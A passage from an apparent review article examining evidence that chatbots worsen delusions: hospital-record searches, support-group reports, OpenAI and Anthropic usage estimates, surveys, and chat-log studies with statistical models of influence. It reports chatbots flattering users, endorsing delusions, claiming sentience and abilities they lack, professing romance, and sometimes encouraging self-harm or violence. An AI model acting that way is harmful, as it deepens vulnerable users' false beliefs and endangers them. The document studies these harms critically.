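Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who raised the possibility of chatbot delusions in 2023, ran a similar search in Denmark with two colleagues at Aarhus. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* describes 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening or consolidating delusions. The details appear in a news report by Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*. The team had more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, from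 September 2022 to June 2025, in a region of 1.4 million people. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested.

The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read every note and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 38 patients with possible harm, 11 had worsened delusions. In six cases, chatbots seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts or supplied information about self-injury, and five patients had used them to count calories in a way that worsened an eating disorder. The researchers also found a few cases of mania and of compulsive use by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

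The notes also described good uses. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot for company, for a kind of talk therapy or to learn about their symptoms, and another 20 had used one for practical tasks.

Staff have more reason to record that ChatGPT told a patient to stop taking lithium than that it helped a patient with a cover letter. The 126 patients are therefore mostly those whose chatbot use seemed medically relevant to somebody, so the figure of 38 in 126 does not show that chatbots harm 30% of patients who use them.

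The count of 11 cases among 54,000 patients may leave out patients whose delusions were worsened by chatbots. A case was counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, a staff member wrote it down and the note contained one of the search words. A note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika would not have matched. The notes also can't show what share of cases staff recorded. If they recorded one in ten, there were about 110 cases rather than 11.

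Østergaard thinks the search found only "the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. It probably did miss many cases, but nobody knows how many. Mentions of harm in the notes rose over time, and he attributes part of that rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Greater awareness would increase such mentions even if the number of affected patients stayed the same.

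He also argues that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and urges caution, which is reasonable given the harm a psychotic episode can do. However, everyone in the records was already a psychiatric patient, so the study can't show that these patients are at higher risk than other people. Some of the 38 might also have got worse without a chatbot.

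### Psychiatrists' impressions

Harvard psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients that never came. He says in the Harvard Gazette that his colleagues are not seeing people arrive at hospital saying "AI caused this". But people in the middle of a psychotic episode seldom think they are ill, so they are unlikely to say that software made them ill.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt had the opposite impression. Psychiatric News reported that they searched the records because they had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions. Both impressions could arise because cases were rare. Even after GPT-4o's release, the search found only about one affected patient a month in the whole medical centre. A psychiatrist there could easily go a year without seeing one, while a colleague who happened to see three might suspect a trend. Records are a better guide than either impression, but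 only if someone has asked patients about their chatbot use.

### 185 accounts sent to a support group

People who never see a psychiatrist can't appear in hospital records, but they may write to a support group such as the Human Line Project, which is for people who say AI chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports sent through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and reports with too little detail left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, mostly from relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians coded what each report described.

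They judged that 102 of the 185 people (55%) had delusions. Of these, 57% had grandiose beliefs, 34% had persecutory ones, and 46% believed that the AI was conscious. This is further evidence that chatbot delusions tend to be grandiose, although people with persecutory delusions may be less willing to fill in a stranger's online form. Only six of the 185 reports mentioned hallucinations.

The first-hand and second-hand accounts differ a great deal:

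| | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 30 | 38 |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Very intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Used the chatbot for company | 31.6% | 7.8% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |

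The form for relatives did not ask about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, so the 8.9% in the second-hand column covers only the cases in which a relative volunteered one. It does not show that nine in ten affected people had been mentally healthy. The overall figure of 32.4% is also too low to be useful, because it counts everyone whose relative did not mention a diagnosis as having none.

The first-hand figure of 54.7% is more informative, but it covers everyone who reported harm to their own mental health, and fewer than half of them had delusions. Others described anxiety, depression or compulsive use. The share with an earlier diagnosis could be higher or lower among those with delusions. People with a diagnosis may also be more likely to notice a change in their mental health, find a support group and write to it.

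The missing question also affects the estimate of how many people had become mentally ill for the first time. The clinicians suspected a first illness in 58.9% of second-hand reports, but a relapse would look like a first illness if nobody mentioned an earlier one. Their agreement on this item was poor, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement on delusions was moderate, at 0.52, because short accounts often leave out how firmly the person held the belief.

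Isolation has the opposite problem, because the relatives' form included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and listed isolation again among the types of harm to tick. That probably explains much of the 84.4%. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat isolation as an outcome. The same tick could describe a man who had seen nobody for two years before he opened ChatGPT or one who dropped his friends because of it. The reports can't show whether isolated people are more likely to develop delusions, although companionship was the most common reason given for using the chatbot.

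Only 15.7% of reports mentioned lost sleep, but seven of the nine people in the published cases slept badly. The low percentage is weak evidence against a role for sleep, because the form relatives filled in had no question about it, and a doctor writing a case report would normally ask.

Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI had made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April and had also let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. But the project collected reports from August onwards, when people could easily recall the spring and summer and newspapers were running many similar stories. Someone whose episode happened in 2023 may never have connected it with the chatbot.

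These accounts are better evidence of what happens to people who are harmed. A fifth had been in hospital, a sixth had lost a job, and four relatives reported a suicide. But because the sample includes no one who had a similar delusion and came to no harm, it can't show which deluded users are most likely to be harmed.

### OpenAI's estimate

AI companies can see conversations that never lead to a hospital visit or a complaint. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. At that size, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

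OpenAI warns that its system flags some people wrongly, and when the condition is rare, even a low error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If 200 out of a million users were in a psychotic or manic crisis, a system might detect 160 of them and wrongly flag 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people. It would then flag 660 users, or about 0.07%, although the true figure was 0.02% and about three-quarters of the flagged users were not in crisis. A system that missed most real cases and raised few false alarms could also produce 0.07%, but the true figure would then be higher. OpenAI doesn't publish the error rates needed to tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

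The estimate also doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill when they used it. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1% of people at some point in their lives, which would be about eight million of ChatGPT's users. Some of them would talk about their delusions with a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The 0.07% figure is therefore consistent with chatbots causing many delusions or none.

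A weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one. The share of users who show signs in a year would be about 0.07% if the same people showed them every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people every week. The true figure is presumably in between, since episodes of psychosis and mania often last for weeks or months.

OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company says its categories overlap but doesn't say by how much, so the numbers can't show whether attached users are more likely to have signs of psychosis. It also said its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, and that later estimates might not be comparable. Bergson and colleagues still cited the 0.07% figure a year later.

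### Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied its chatbot's replies as well as signs of illness in users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. One rating measured how likely a conversation was to distort the user's view of reality. It was "severe" if the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or made up information.

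About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, were severe by this standard. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have actually adopted a distorted belief. Some users, for example, thanked Claude for opening their eyes or confronted a supposed conspirator. Some of these conversations resemble the published cases, with Claude telling users over dozens of exchanges that they were right about organised stalking or that they were prophets.

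Many of the other conversations had little to do with psychosis. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common subject was what somebody else thought or felt. If Claude encourages a woman to believe that her ex-boyfriend secretly misses her, she may end up with a distorted view of reality, but she doesn't have a delusion.

Sharma and colleagues also measured four things about the user that they expected to make such conversations more harmful. They call them amplifying factors:

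| Factor | What it means | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A crisis, a major upheaval or isolation | Someone in immediate danger |
| Attachment | A strong emotional bond with the chatbot | Someone who no longer knows who they are without it |
| Reliance | Needing the chatbot to get through the day | Someone who can't decide whether to shower or eat first |
| Authority projection | Treating the chatbot as wiser than oneself | Someone who calls it "Master" and asks its permission |

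Severe vulnerability was the most common factor, at about one conversation in 300. In general, the stronger each factor was, the more often the conversation was potentially harmful, and the more often the user showed signs of having been affected. Those signs were most strongly linked to authority projection and attachment. This fits the argument that users who trust a chatbot's judgement too much are at particular risk, even if they are not lonely and have no earlier illness.

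These findings call for caution, though, because the same AI model rated both the user and the outcome from the same conversation. If a user writes "you know better than me, you've opened my eyes", that one line is evidence of both authority projection and a changed belief, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other. The links with the four factors also cover harms other than distorted beliefs, such as sending a message that Claude had written and regretting it. Because the researchers could see only single conversations, they couldn't tell whether someone treated Claude as a master before or after adopting the belief.

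The analysis provides only limited evidence that isolation is necessary. Of the users who relied heavily on Claude, about a quarter seemed to have no working support from other people, while most had some. Among the vulnerable users, strong support was more common than none. The analysis doesn't include the same figures for ordinary users, so isolation may still raise the risk substantially.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Potentially harmful ones became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Many of the harms reported to the Human Line Project began around the same time, but these conversations were with Claude, so the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o can't directly explain the rise. Anthropic had released new models in May, which may have contributed. People may also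 have become more willing to confide in chatbots, or a different kind of user may have started giving ratings.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that might distort their view of reality, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. If affected users are mostly pleased, a company that waits for complaints will miss them, and so will a support group until they stop believing or a relative writes in.

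### Surveys of young adults and the public

Surveys can include people who use chatbots without coming to harm. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Participants answered questions about 21 unusual experiences and how distressing they were, using a questionnaire that clinicians use to find people who may be in the prodrome. Of the 846 who had used AI, 241 scored above the cut-off for elevated risk.

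People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more. Twenty-two per cent used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of low scorers, and 18% started six or more conversations on a typical day, compared with 9.5%. Their sessions were not significantly longer. This is a little surprising, since Torous names very long conversations as a risk, but the survey only distinguished between sessions of more and less than half an hour, so it could not identify very long ones.

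Scores were more closely related to how people used chatbots than to whether they used them. Scores correlated with using AI for emotional support (0.33), for romance or sex (0.23), and for learning and routine tasks (about 0.15 each). People who saw the chatbot as a therapist scored almost twice as high on average as those who did not. Even so, a correlation of 0.33 means that emotional use accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

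Buck and Maheux also wrote questions about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as having paranoid thoughts about it or using it to reinforce grandiose beliefs. Depending on the question, 13% to 31% of the high-scoring group agreed. These figures can't be read as rates of delusion, because more than a quarter of all participants scored above the cut-off, far more than will ever become psychotic. Buck and Maheux stress that only a clinician can establish that someone is at high risk. People who report odd experiences on one questionnaire are also likely to report them on another, whether or not chatbots contribute to those experiences.

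The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show whether the chatbot use or the unusual experiences came first. People with unusual and distressing experiences may look for comfort from a chatbot, especially if they can't afford a therapist. They would then be more exposed to any harm, even if the chatbot hadn't caused their experiences. Diel and colleagues' review similarly found that people with problematic chatbot use, marked by dependency and withdrawal, tend to have more mental health symptoms. Heavy users also tend to be lonelier, but the loneliness could have come first.

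The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs public surveys about AI, asked people about others as well as themselves. In CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 13.7% said they had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. The share of people affected could be lower, because several friends can notice the same person. If everyone had five people close enough to notice, about 3% of the population being affected would produce that result. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a distortion, and some may have counted behaviour as mild as quoting ChatGPT in conversation.

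CIP also found that people with more delusional thinking used chatbots more compulsively (a correlation of 0.45) and were more likely to hide their use from family and therapists (0.42). If that is right, hospital records and relatives' reports will tend to miss the people with the strongest delusional beliefs. Secrecy is a common feature of paranoia, so the hiding could come from the illness.

### Missing denominators

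Several of these percentages look alike, which makes it tempting to treat them as measurements of the same thing:

| Source | What was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients with psychosis that chatbot use had worsened, according to their notes | All mental health patients over 40 months | 0.013% |
| Østergaard's team | Patients with worsened delusions, according to their notes | All psychiatric patients over 34 months | 0.02% |
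| OpenAI | People with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users in one week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | Conversations in one week | 0.076% |
| Buck and Maheux | Young adults with high scores for unusual experiences | Survey participants who had used AI | 28% |

The Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% doesn't match OpenAI's estimate for users, which is five times as high, though Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with it. The two also measure different things, so even identical numbers would have been a coincidence. OpenAI's figure covers anyone who seemed psychotic or manic in a single week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure covers patients with a diagnosis whose doctors blamed a chatbot at some point in more than three years.

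Allan Brooks would be counted differently under each method. His three weeks with ChatGPT were one very long conversation. A count of conversations would include him once, the same as someone who had a single odd exchange. A weekly count of users could include him in three or four different weeks, and a count of messages could include him many hundreds of times. A search of psychiatric hospital records might not find him at all.

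The published rate of 0.013% is a share of all Vanderbilt's mental health patients, so it doesn't measure the risk among chatbot users. If 5% of those patients, or about 10,800 people, had a psychotic disorder, the 28 affected patients would be 0.26% of that group. If only a third of the 10,800 used chatbots, the share would be 0.8%, and if doctors had also recorded only one case in ten, it would be 8%. All of these estimates are consistent with the published rate, but the lowest would be a minor concern and the highest would be a reason to ask every patient with psychosis about chatbots.

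Nobody knows which of these sources is most accurate, because there is little information on how many psychiatric patients use chatbots. In surveys of the general public and of chatbot users, between a quarter and a half of respondents say they use chatbots for mental health. But *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that such estimates are largely missing for people in treatment. Hospitals could start collecting this information cheaply by adding a question about chatbot use to their existing questions about alcohol and drugs.

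Researchers could also learn who is at risk without knowing the total number of users. They could ask every patient who arrives with a new delusion how much they had used chatbots in the month before their first symptoms, then ask the same of people of similar age who are well. If 30% of the patients and 15% of the others had used chatbots for more than two hours a day, the odds of heavy use would be about 2.4 times as high among the patients. Researchers could ask both groups about sleep, drugs and family history to see how much of that difference remained after accounting for them. The prodrome would still make timing hard to establish, since people are often wrong about when their symptoms began, but dated chat logs could help check their memories.

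## Chat logs from people who had delusions

Doctors' notes and relatives' reports describe conversations afterwards, and Anthropic's researchers could examine only one conversation at a time. A full chat log records everything the user and the chatbot wrote, in order, sometimes over years. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have collected logs from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) counted the kinds of messages in these logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Mehta and colleagues used the same logs to estimate how strongly each side's delusional messages affected what the other wrote next. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the logs into a test for other chatbots in *DelusionEval*.

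### The 19 users

The researchers found the 19 participants through the Human Line Project and media contacts, and some had already appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Two people contributed 48% of the messages, while five others supplied one conversation each. When the files recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

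Only four participants gave their age and sex (three men and a woman, aged 30 to 55), and the researchers had no official diagnoses. The logs therefore can't show whether men or young adults are at higher risk, or how many of the 19 had a delusion that a psychiatrist would recognise.

Nine participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed the chatbot's sentience at length. Four believed they had supernatural powers, and three felt someone was watching them. The delusions were mostly grandiose, as in the press cases and the support-group reports, though all three sources draw partly on the same small community of people. One participant, who believed that OpenAI was killing sentient machines, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

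Many of the conversations began innocently. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. A third talked about physics, came to believe they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Some participants invented greetings or coded messages to check that a new chat still contained "their" chatbot, and worried that the company would erase it.

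For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode, and heard similar stories. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or working with the chatbot on a grand theory. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority, which fits Anthropic's finding that signs of a changed belief were strongly linked to treating Claude as wiser than oneself. The interviewees also mentioned lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships, which chat logs don't reliably record.

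Even a full log leaves out some of the conversation. When a ChatGPT user edits a message or asks for a new answer, the program stores the alternatives as branches, and the researchers had to choose one branch to analyse. A user who kept asking for new answers until the chatbot agreed could therefore leave a log in which the chatbot seems to have agreed straight away.

### How a language model labelled the messages

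Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a user expressing loneliness or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They used a language model to score each message from 0 to 10 on how clearly each code applied, with the three preceding messages as context. They then set a cut-off of 7 or 9, depending on the code.

The codes fall into five groups. The percentages below are averages of the 19 participants' individual rates, so someone with 125 messages counts as much as someone with 121,415.

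| Group | Number of codes | Examples and how common they were |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 | Praise or encouragement (65.0% of chatbot messages); claims that the user or idea has grand significance (37.5%); restating what the user said (36.3%); explaining away contrary evidence (2.7%) |
| Delusional content | 8 | Endorsing a delusion (15.5% of user messages, 29.4% of chatbot messages); chatbot claiming or implying sentience (21.2%); chatbot claiming abilities it lacks (36.7%) |
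| Relationship | 5 | User expressing friendship (21.6% of user messages); chatbot expressing romantic interest (9.1% of chatbot messages) |
| Mental health | 2 | User expressing isolation (1.6% of user messages); user mentioning their own diagnosis (1.4%) |
| Harm to self or others | 8 | User expressing suicidal thoughts (69 messages) or violent thoughts (82 messages) |

To check the labels, seven team members rated 560 messages, with three people judging each one. They agreed moderately well, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The language model's agreement with the majority was slightly lower, at 0.57. It missed few of the messages that people had picked out, but the majority agreed with only 183 of the 299 messages it labelled as matching a code.

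The model applied some codes much more reliably than others. When it found a chatbot claiming sentience, people agreed in 13 of 14 messages, so the 21.2% figure is fairly trustworthy. For claims of grand significance, they agreed in only 4 of 13, so the true rate may be far below 37.5%.

The result of the check on delusional user messages was in between. People agreed with the model on 8 of the 12 messages it had marked as delusional, and found two more among the eight it had not marked. Twenty messages are too few to correct the 15.5% figure, which could be much too high or much too low. The code is also broader than "delusion" in psychiatry. It covers any sincere belief that is impossible or extremely implausible, apart from common ones such as religion and astrology. A single message can't show whether the person would have given up the belief if a friend had objected.

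Contrary evidence seems to have come up rarely. The model labeled fewer than 3% of messages as ones where the chatbot explained such evidence away, although the human raters could hardly agree on what counted. If the figure is roughly right, the chatbots mostly encouraged users without having to explain away any objections, as one might expect when nobody else is in the conversation.

The study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, so it is hard to know how unusual these rates are. GPT-4o was known for flattery and might also have praised 65% of an accountant's questions about spreadsheets. A novelist who used it every evening to write about conscious machines might also have a log full of talk about awakening and souls. Moore and colleagues therefore warn against using the codes to separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

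### Romance, sentience and long conversations

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 logs the chatbot repeatedly claimed or implied that it was. Fifteen participants each sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in it. After such a message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

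Romantic messages were also associated with longer conversations. The researchers counted how many messages followed each message in a conversation, then compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative point, such as halfway through. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as many messages as they did after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued for over 50% more messages.

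The comparison can't establish that a chatbot's professions of love keep people typing, though they could well do so. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, whatever it contains, so anything more common in long conversations will seem to prolong them. People may also talk for longer because they are already in love, and a chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. Moore and colleagues accept that romantic talk could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

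A few people also account for many of the chatbot's romantic messages. These made up 9.1% of the chatbot's messages in the average participant's log but about 22% of all chatbot messages combined, so the longest logs must have contained a higher proportion of them. Romance may keep people talking, or one or two of the most talkative participants may simply have been in love with the chatbot.

Romantic attachment and delusion did not always go together. In the messages just after a user expressed romantic interest, the user's own delusional statements were less than half as common as usual. The researchers also noticed two groups of users. Some befriended the chatbot and believed they were making fantastic discoveries with it, while others had a romance with it and engaged in erotic role-play. With only 19 people, this split is just an impression, but if it is real, a person who never develops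 romantic feelings for a chatbot could still be vulnerable to believing that the two of them have made a breakthrough in physics.

### Isolation and earlier diagnoses

Sixteen of the 19 people wrote at least five messages about feeling alone, misunderstood or cut off from others. The isolation labels are among the most reliable, since human reviewers agreed with nine of the ten they checked, so loneliness seems to have been common in this group. It came up in only 1.6% of messages, but someone can be very lonely and still write mostly about other subjects.

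As with the support-group reports, the count doesn't show whether the loneliness came before or after the delusion. But most of the longer logs have dates, so researchers could check whether messages about loneliness usually appear before delusional ones.

Fifteen of the 19 people (79%) mentioned a mental disorder of their own in at least five messages. Among people who wrote to the Human Line Project about themselves, 54.7% reported an earlier diagnosis. The difference suggests that a previous disorder is more common in these cases than it appears from news stories, perhaps because people tell a chatbot things about their history that they would not tell a journalist.

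But the code also covers self-diagnosed disorders, so "I think I have ADHD" counts as much as a hospital stay for psychosis. Human reviewers agreed with only six of the ten diagnosis labels they checked, and a participant who wrote tens of thousands of messages could easily reach five such labels through mistakes alone. Many adults in the general population also have some diagnosis. The figure doesn't show how many of the 19 had been psychotic before, which would be more useful for judging whether chatbots affect people with no such history.

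Jared Moore, who led the study, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that a chatbot's enthusiasm can destabilise "a user who is primed for delusion". This is plausible and fits the stress-vulnerability model, but these logs contain little that would help recognise such a user in advance.

### Replies to people in crisis

The language model marked 81 messages in the logs as suicidal and 133 as violent. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 69 of the suicidal messages and 82 of the violent ones. The chatbots acknowledged the person's pain after 66.2% of the suicidal messages and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4%. They encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%.

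A language model labelled the chatbots as discouraging violence after 16.7% of violent messages and encouraging or assisting it after 33.3%. The second figure may be much too high, because when people checked ten messages labelled as assisting violence, they agreed with three. Most of the violent messages also came from very few users, and only two of the 19 wrote five or more. The replies were sometimes dangerous, but these percentages are a poor guide to how often other people in crisis would receive such replies.

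### Four paths of influence

Counting messages can't show whether a chatbot strengthened a belief or merely went along with it. Mehta and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by looking at order. Their data contained 27,677 user messages and 59,822 chatbot messages that the language model had labelled as endorsing a delusion, or 15.3% and 28.6% of each side's total. They asked how well such messages predict later ones, and distinguished four paths:

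- From user to chatbot: the chatbot takes up what the user believes.
- From chatbot to user: the chatbot's agreement leads the user to voice the belief again.
- From the user's earlier messages to the same user's later ones: people tend to stick to what they have already said.
- From the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones: a language model continues the text in front of it, and that text includes its previous replies.

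Each path has a strength, β, and a decay rate, λ. The calculation keeps a running total for each path, and each delusional message adds 1 to it. Before each new message from the speaker being predicted, the total shrinks to e^(−λ) of its previous size (e is about 2.718). The influence on that new message is β times what remains, so one delusional message has an influence of βe^(−λn) n turns later. The influences of delusional messages sent close together add up. The total returns to zero when a new conversation starts, so the calculation leaves out anything ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats.

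The result is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the next message will be delusional. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7.

In the revised version of October 2026, the path from user to chatbot has a β of 5.68 and a λ of about 1.51. The influence shrinks once before the chatbot answers, so its effect on the first reply is 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25. This multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, so a 5% chance would rise to about 16%.

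The path from chatbot to user starts much lower, with a β of 1.25 (matching the previous figure only by coincidence) and a λ of about 0.86. By the user's next message, the effect has fallen to about 0.53, which multiplies the odds by 1.7, so a 5% chance would become about 8%.

The table shows the influence of one delusional message over the next few turns. The first two rows use the paper's revised estimates, and the other two use the estimates from its first version.

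| Path | β | λ | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Below 0.01 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.24 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The chatbot's influence on the user overtakes the user's influence on the chatbot after about 2.3 turns. Mehta and colleagues correctly conclude that users cause sharp, brief jumps in delusional content while chatbots have a more lasting effect, but both influences are small by then. On the third turn, a delusional message from the user raises the odds of a delusional reply by about 6%, and one from the chatbot raises the odds of a delusional user message by just under 10%. Added up over all later turns, a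 delusional message from a user has more influence on the chatbot (about 1.6) than one from the chatbot has on the user (about 0.9). However, the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages, which probably made up for the smaller influence of each one.

The estimate for users' influence on chatbots is also unstable. In the first version, its β was 2.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31, so the data were compatible with no effect. The estimate more than doubled after the researchers changed how they fitted the model. With the earlier figures, the two influences would have been almost equal on the first turn. The estimate for chatbots' influence on users, which matters more for working out who is vulnerable, changed only from 1.27 to 1.25.

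### The chatbot's influence on itself

A chatbot's own earlier messages had the longest-lasting influence. About half of that influence remained after two and a half of the chatbot's turns, and it built up because delusional replies often followed one another. In the first version's estimates, the chatbot's earlier messages multiplied the odds of another delusional reply by more than seven in about a quarter of cases. Once this influence had risen, it tended to stay high for up to 17 messages.

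The conversation history could explain why Gemini doubted Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery in a new chat but encouraged it when continuing the original one, which already contained weeks of praise. If long histories generally make chatbots more likely to encourage delusions, a user who returns to the same conversation every day would be at higher risk than an equally trusting user who asks the same questions in new chats.

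Users' own delusional messages also predicted their later ones for longer than the chatbot's did. Over all later turns, one delusional message from a user added about 3.0 to that user's log-odds of sending delusional messages, more than three times as much as one from the chatbot. But users and chatbots had about the same average influence on users' later messages, because the chatbots produced many more delusional messages.

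Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots could turn a harmless odd belief into a clinical problem by sustaining it. They cite a study in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychosis. The patients differed mainly in how convinced, preoccupied and distressed they were. The chat logs are some evidence that chatbots increase preoccupation, since people kept returning to the same beliefs. They are weaker evidence about conviction, because the labels record whether a message endorses a delusion but not how sure the person sounds.

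### Does prediction mean influence?

Here, one series of events "influences" another if knowing the first helps predict the second better than the second's past alone does. Economists call this Granger causality, and it is weaker than ordinary causation.

In the first version, including the path from chatbot to user improved the predictions by far more than chance could explain (a chi-squared value of 3,008, where about 8 would have been enough). But with more than 180,000 user messages, even a modest effect produces a very large chi-squared value. On average, including the path raised the predicted probability of what the user actually did by about 0.8%, for example from 85% to 85.7%, so a user's next message is nearly as predictable without the path.

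Even that improvement could come partly from the subject of the conversation. A woman might ask for recipes in the morning and discuss telepathy in the afternoon, when both she and the chatbot write delusional messages. Each side's messages would then predict the other's, even if she would have believed in telepathy whatever the chatbot replied. The calculation accounts for her earlier delusional messages but not for a change of subject, a sleepless night or the start of a manic episode.

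The labelling could also have added to the apparent influence. The researchers gave the language model the three previous messages along with each one it labelled. If a user replied "yes, exactly" to a chatbot that had just called him a prophet, the model might well label his reply delusional because of what the chatbot had written. The researchers told the model to use earlier messages only to clarify meaning, but the meaning of a short reply often depends on them. A fairer test would have people label a sample of user messages without seeing the chatbot's half of the conversation, then check whether the apparent influence remained.

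### Did the chatbot affect everyone in the same way?

The researchers also estimated how much each path varied between participants. The user's influence on the chatbot varied more than the chatbot's influence on the user. In the first version, the standard deviations were 3.77 and 0.63, respectively. The researchers had expected the opposite, since people differ from one another more than copies of the same program do.

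One possible explanation for the large spread is that participants used chatbots in very different ways. A chatbot told to play a prophet will respond to a strange idea differently than one asked to check some equations. Different versions of ChatGPT may also have responded differently. The spread could also be partly a statistical problem, because the user's influence fades so quickly that it is hard to measure from the data.

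The small spread on the other path doesn't establish that nearly everyone is susceptible to chatbots, because 0.63 still leaves room for large differences between people. If people's values follow a bell curve, as the calculation assumes, then for the middle 95% of people, the effect of a delusional reply would range from almost nothing to nearly tripling the odds that the user's next message is delusional.

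The way people joined the study is a bigger obstacle. All 19 took part because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and people who aren't swayed by a chatbot's flattery would have had no reason to send in their logs. A sample recruited this way could make harm look nearly universal even if it were rare. Collecting more messages from the same 19 people wouldn't help, and Mehta and colleagues advise caution because the spread depends on the number of participants.

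Logs from heavy users who stayed well would be much more informative, especially if they had discussed the same subjects with the same model. If a chatbot's delusional replies barely influenced those users, the harmed group would be unusually susceptible, and researchers could look for the causes in illness, sleep or trust in the chatbot. If the replies influenced them as strongly as they influenced the harmed group, most people would be susceptible to some extent, and harm would depend more on how many such replies they received and whether anything interrupted the conversation.

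## Experiments with simulated users and with volunteers

Unlike chat logs, experiments can show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently or if someone else had sent the same messages, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Most experiments on chatbots and delusions use simulated users, which are either language models playing a person or scripts written in advance. These experiments measure how chatbots treat different kinds of user. A person's risk also depends on how they respond to the chatbot's replies, which only experiments with human volunteers can measure.

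### Simulated users built from Reddit posts

*AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of simulated user. One imitated 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about hearing voices, paranoia, feeling unreal and similar experiences. The other imitated people who wrote about subjects such as cooking, physics and home repairs and had never posted in the mental health forums.

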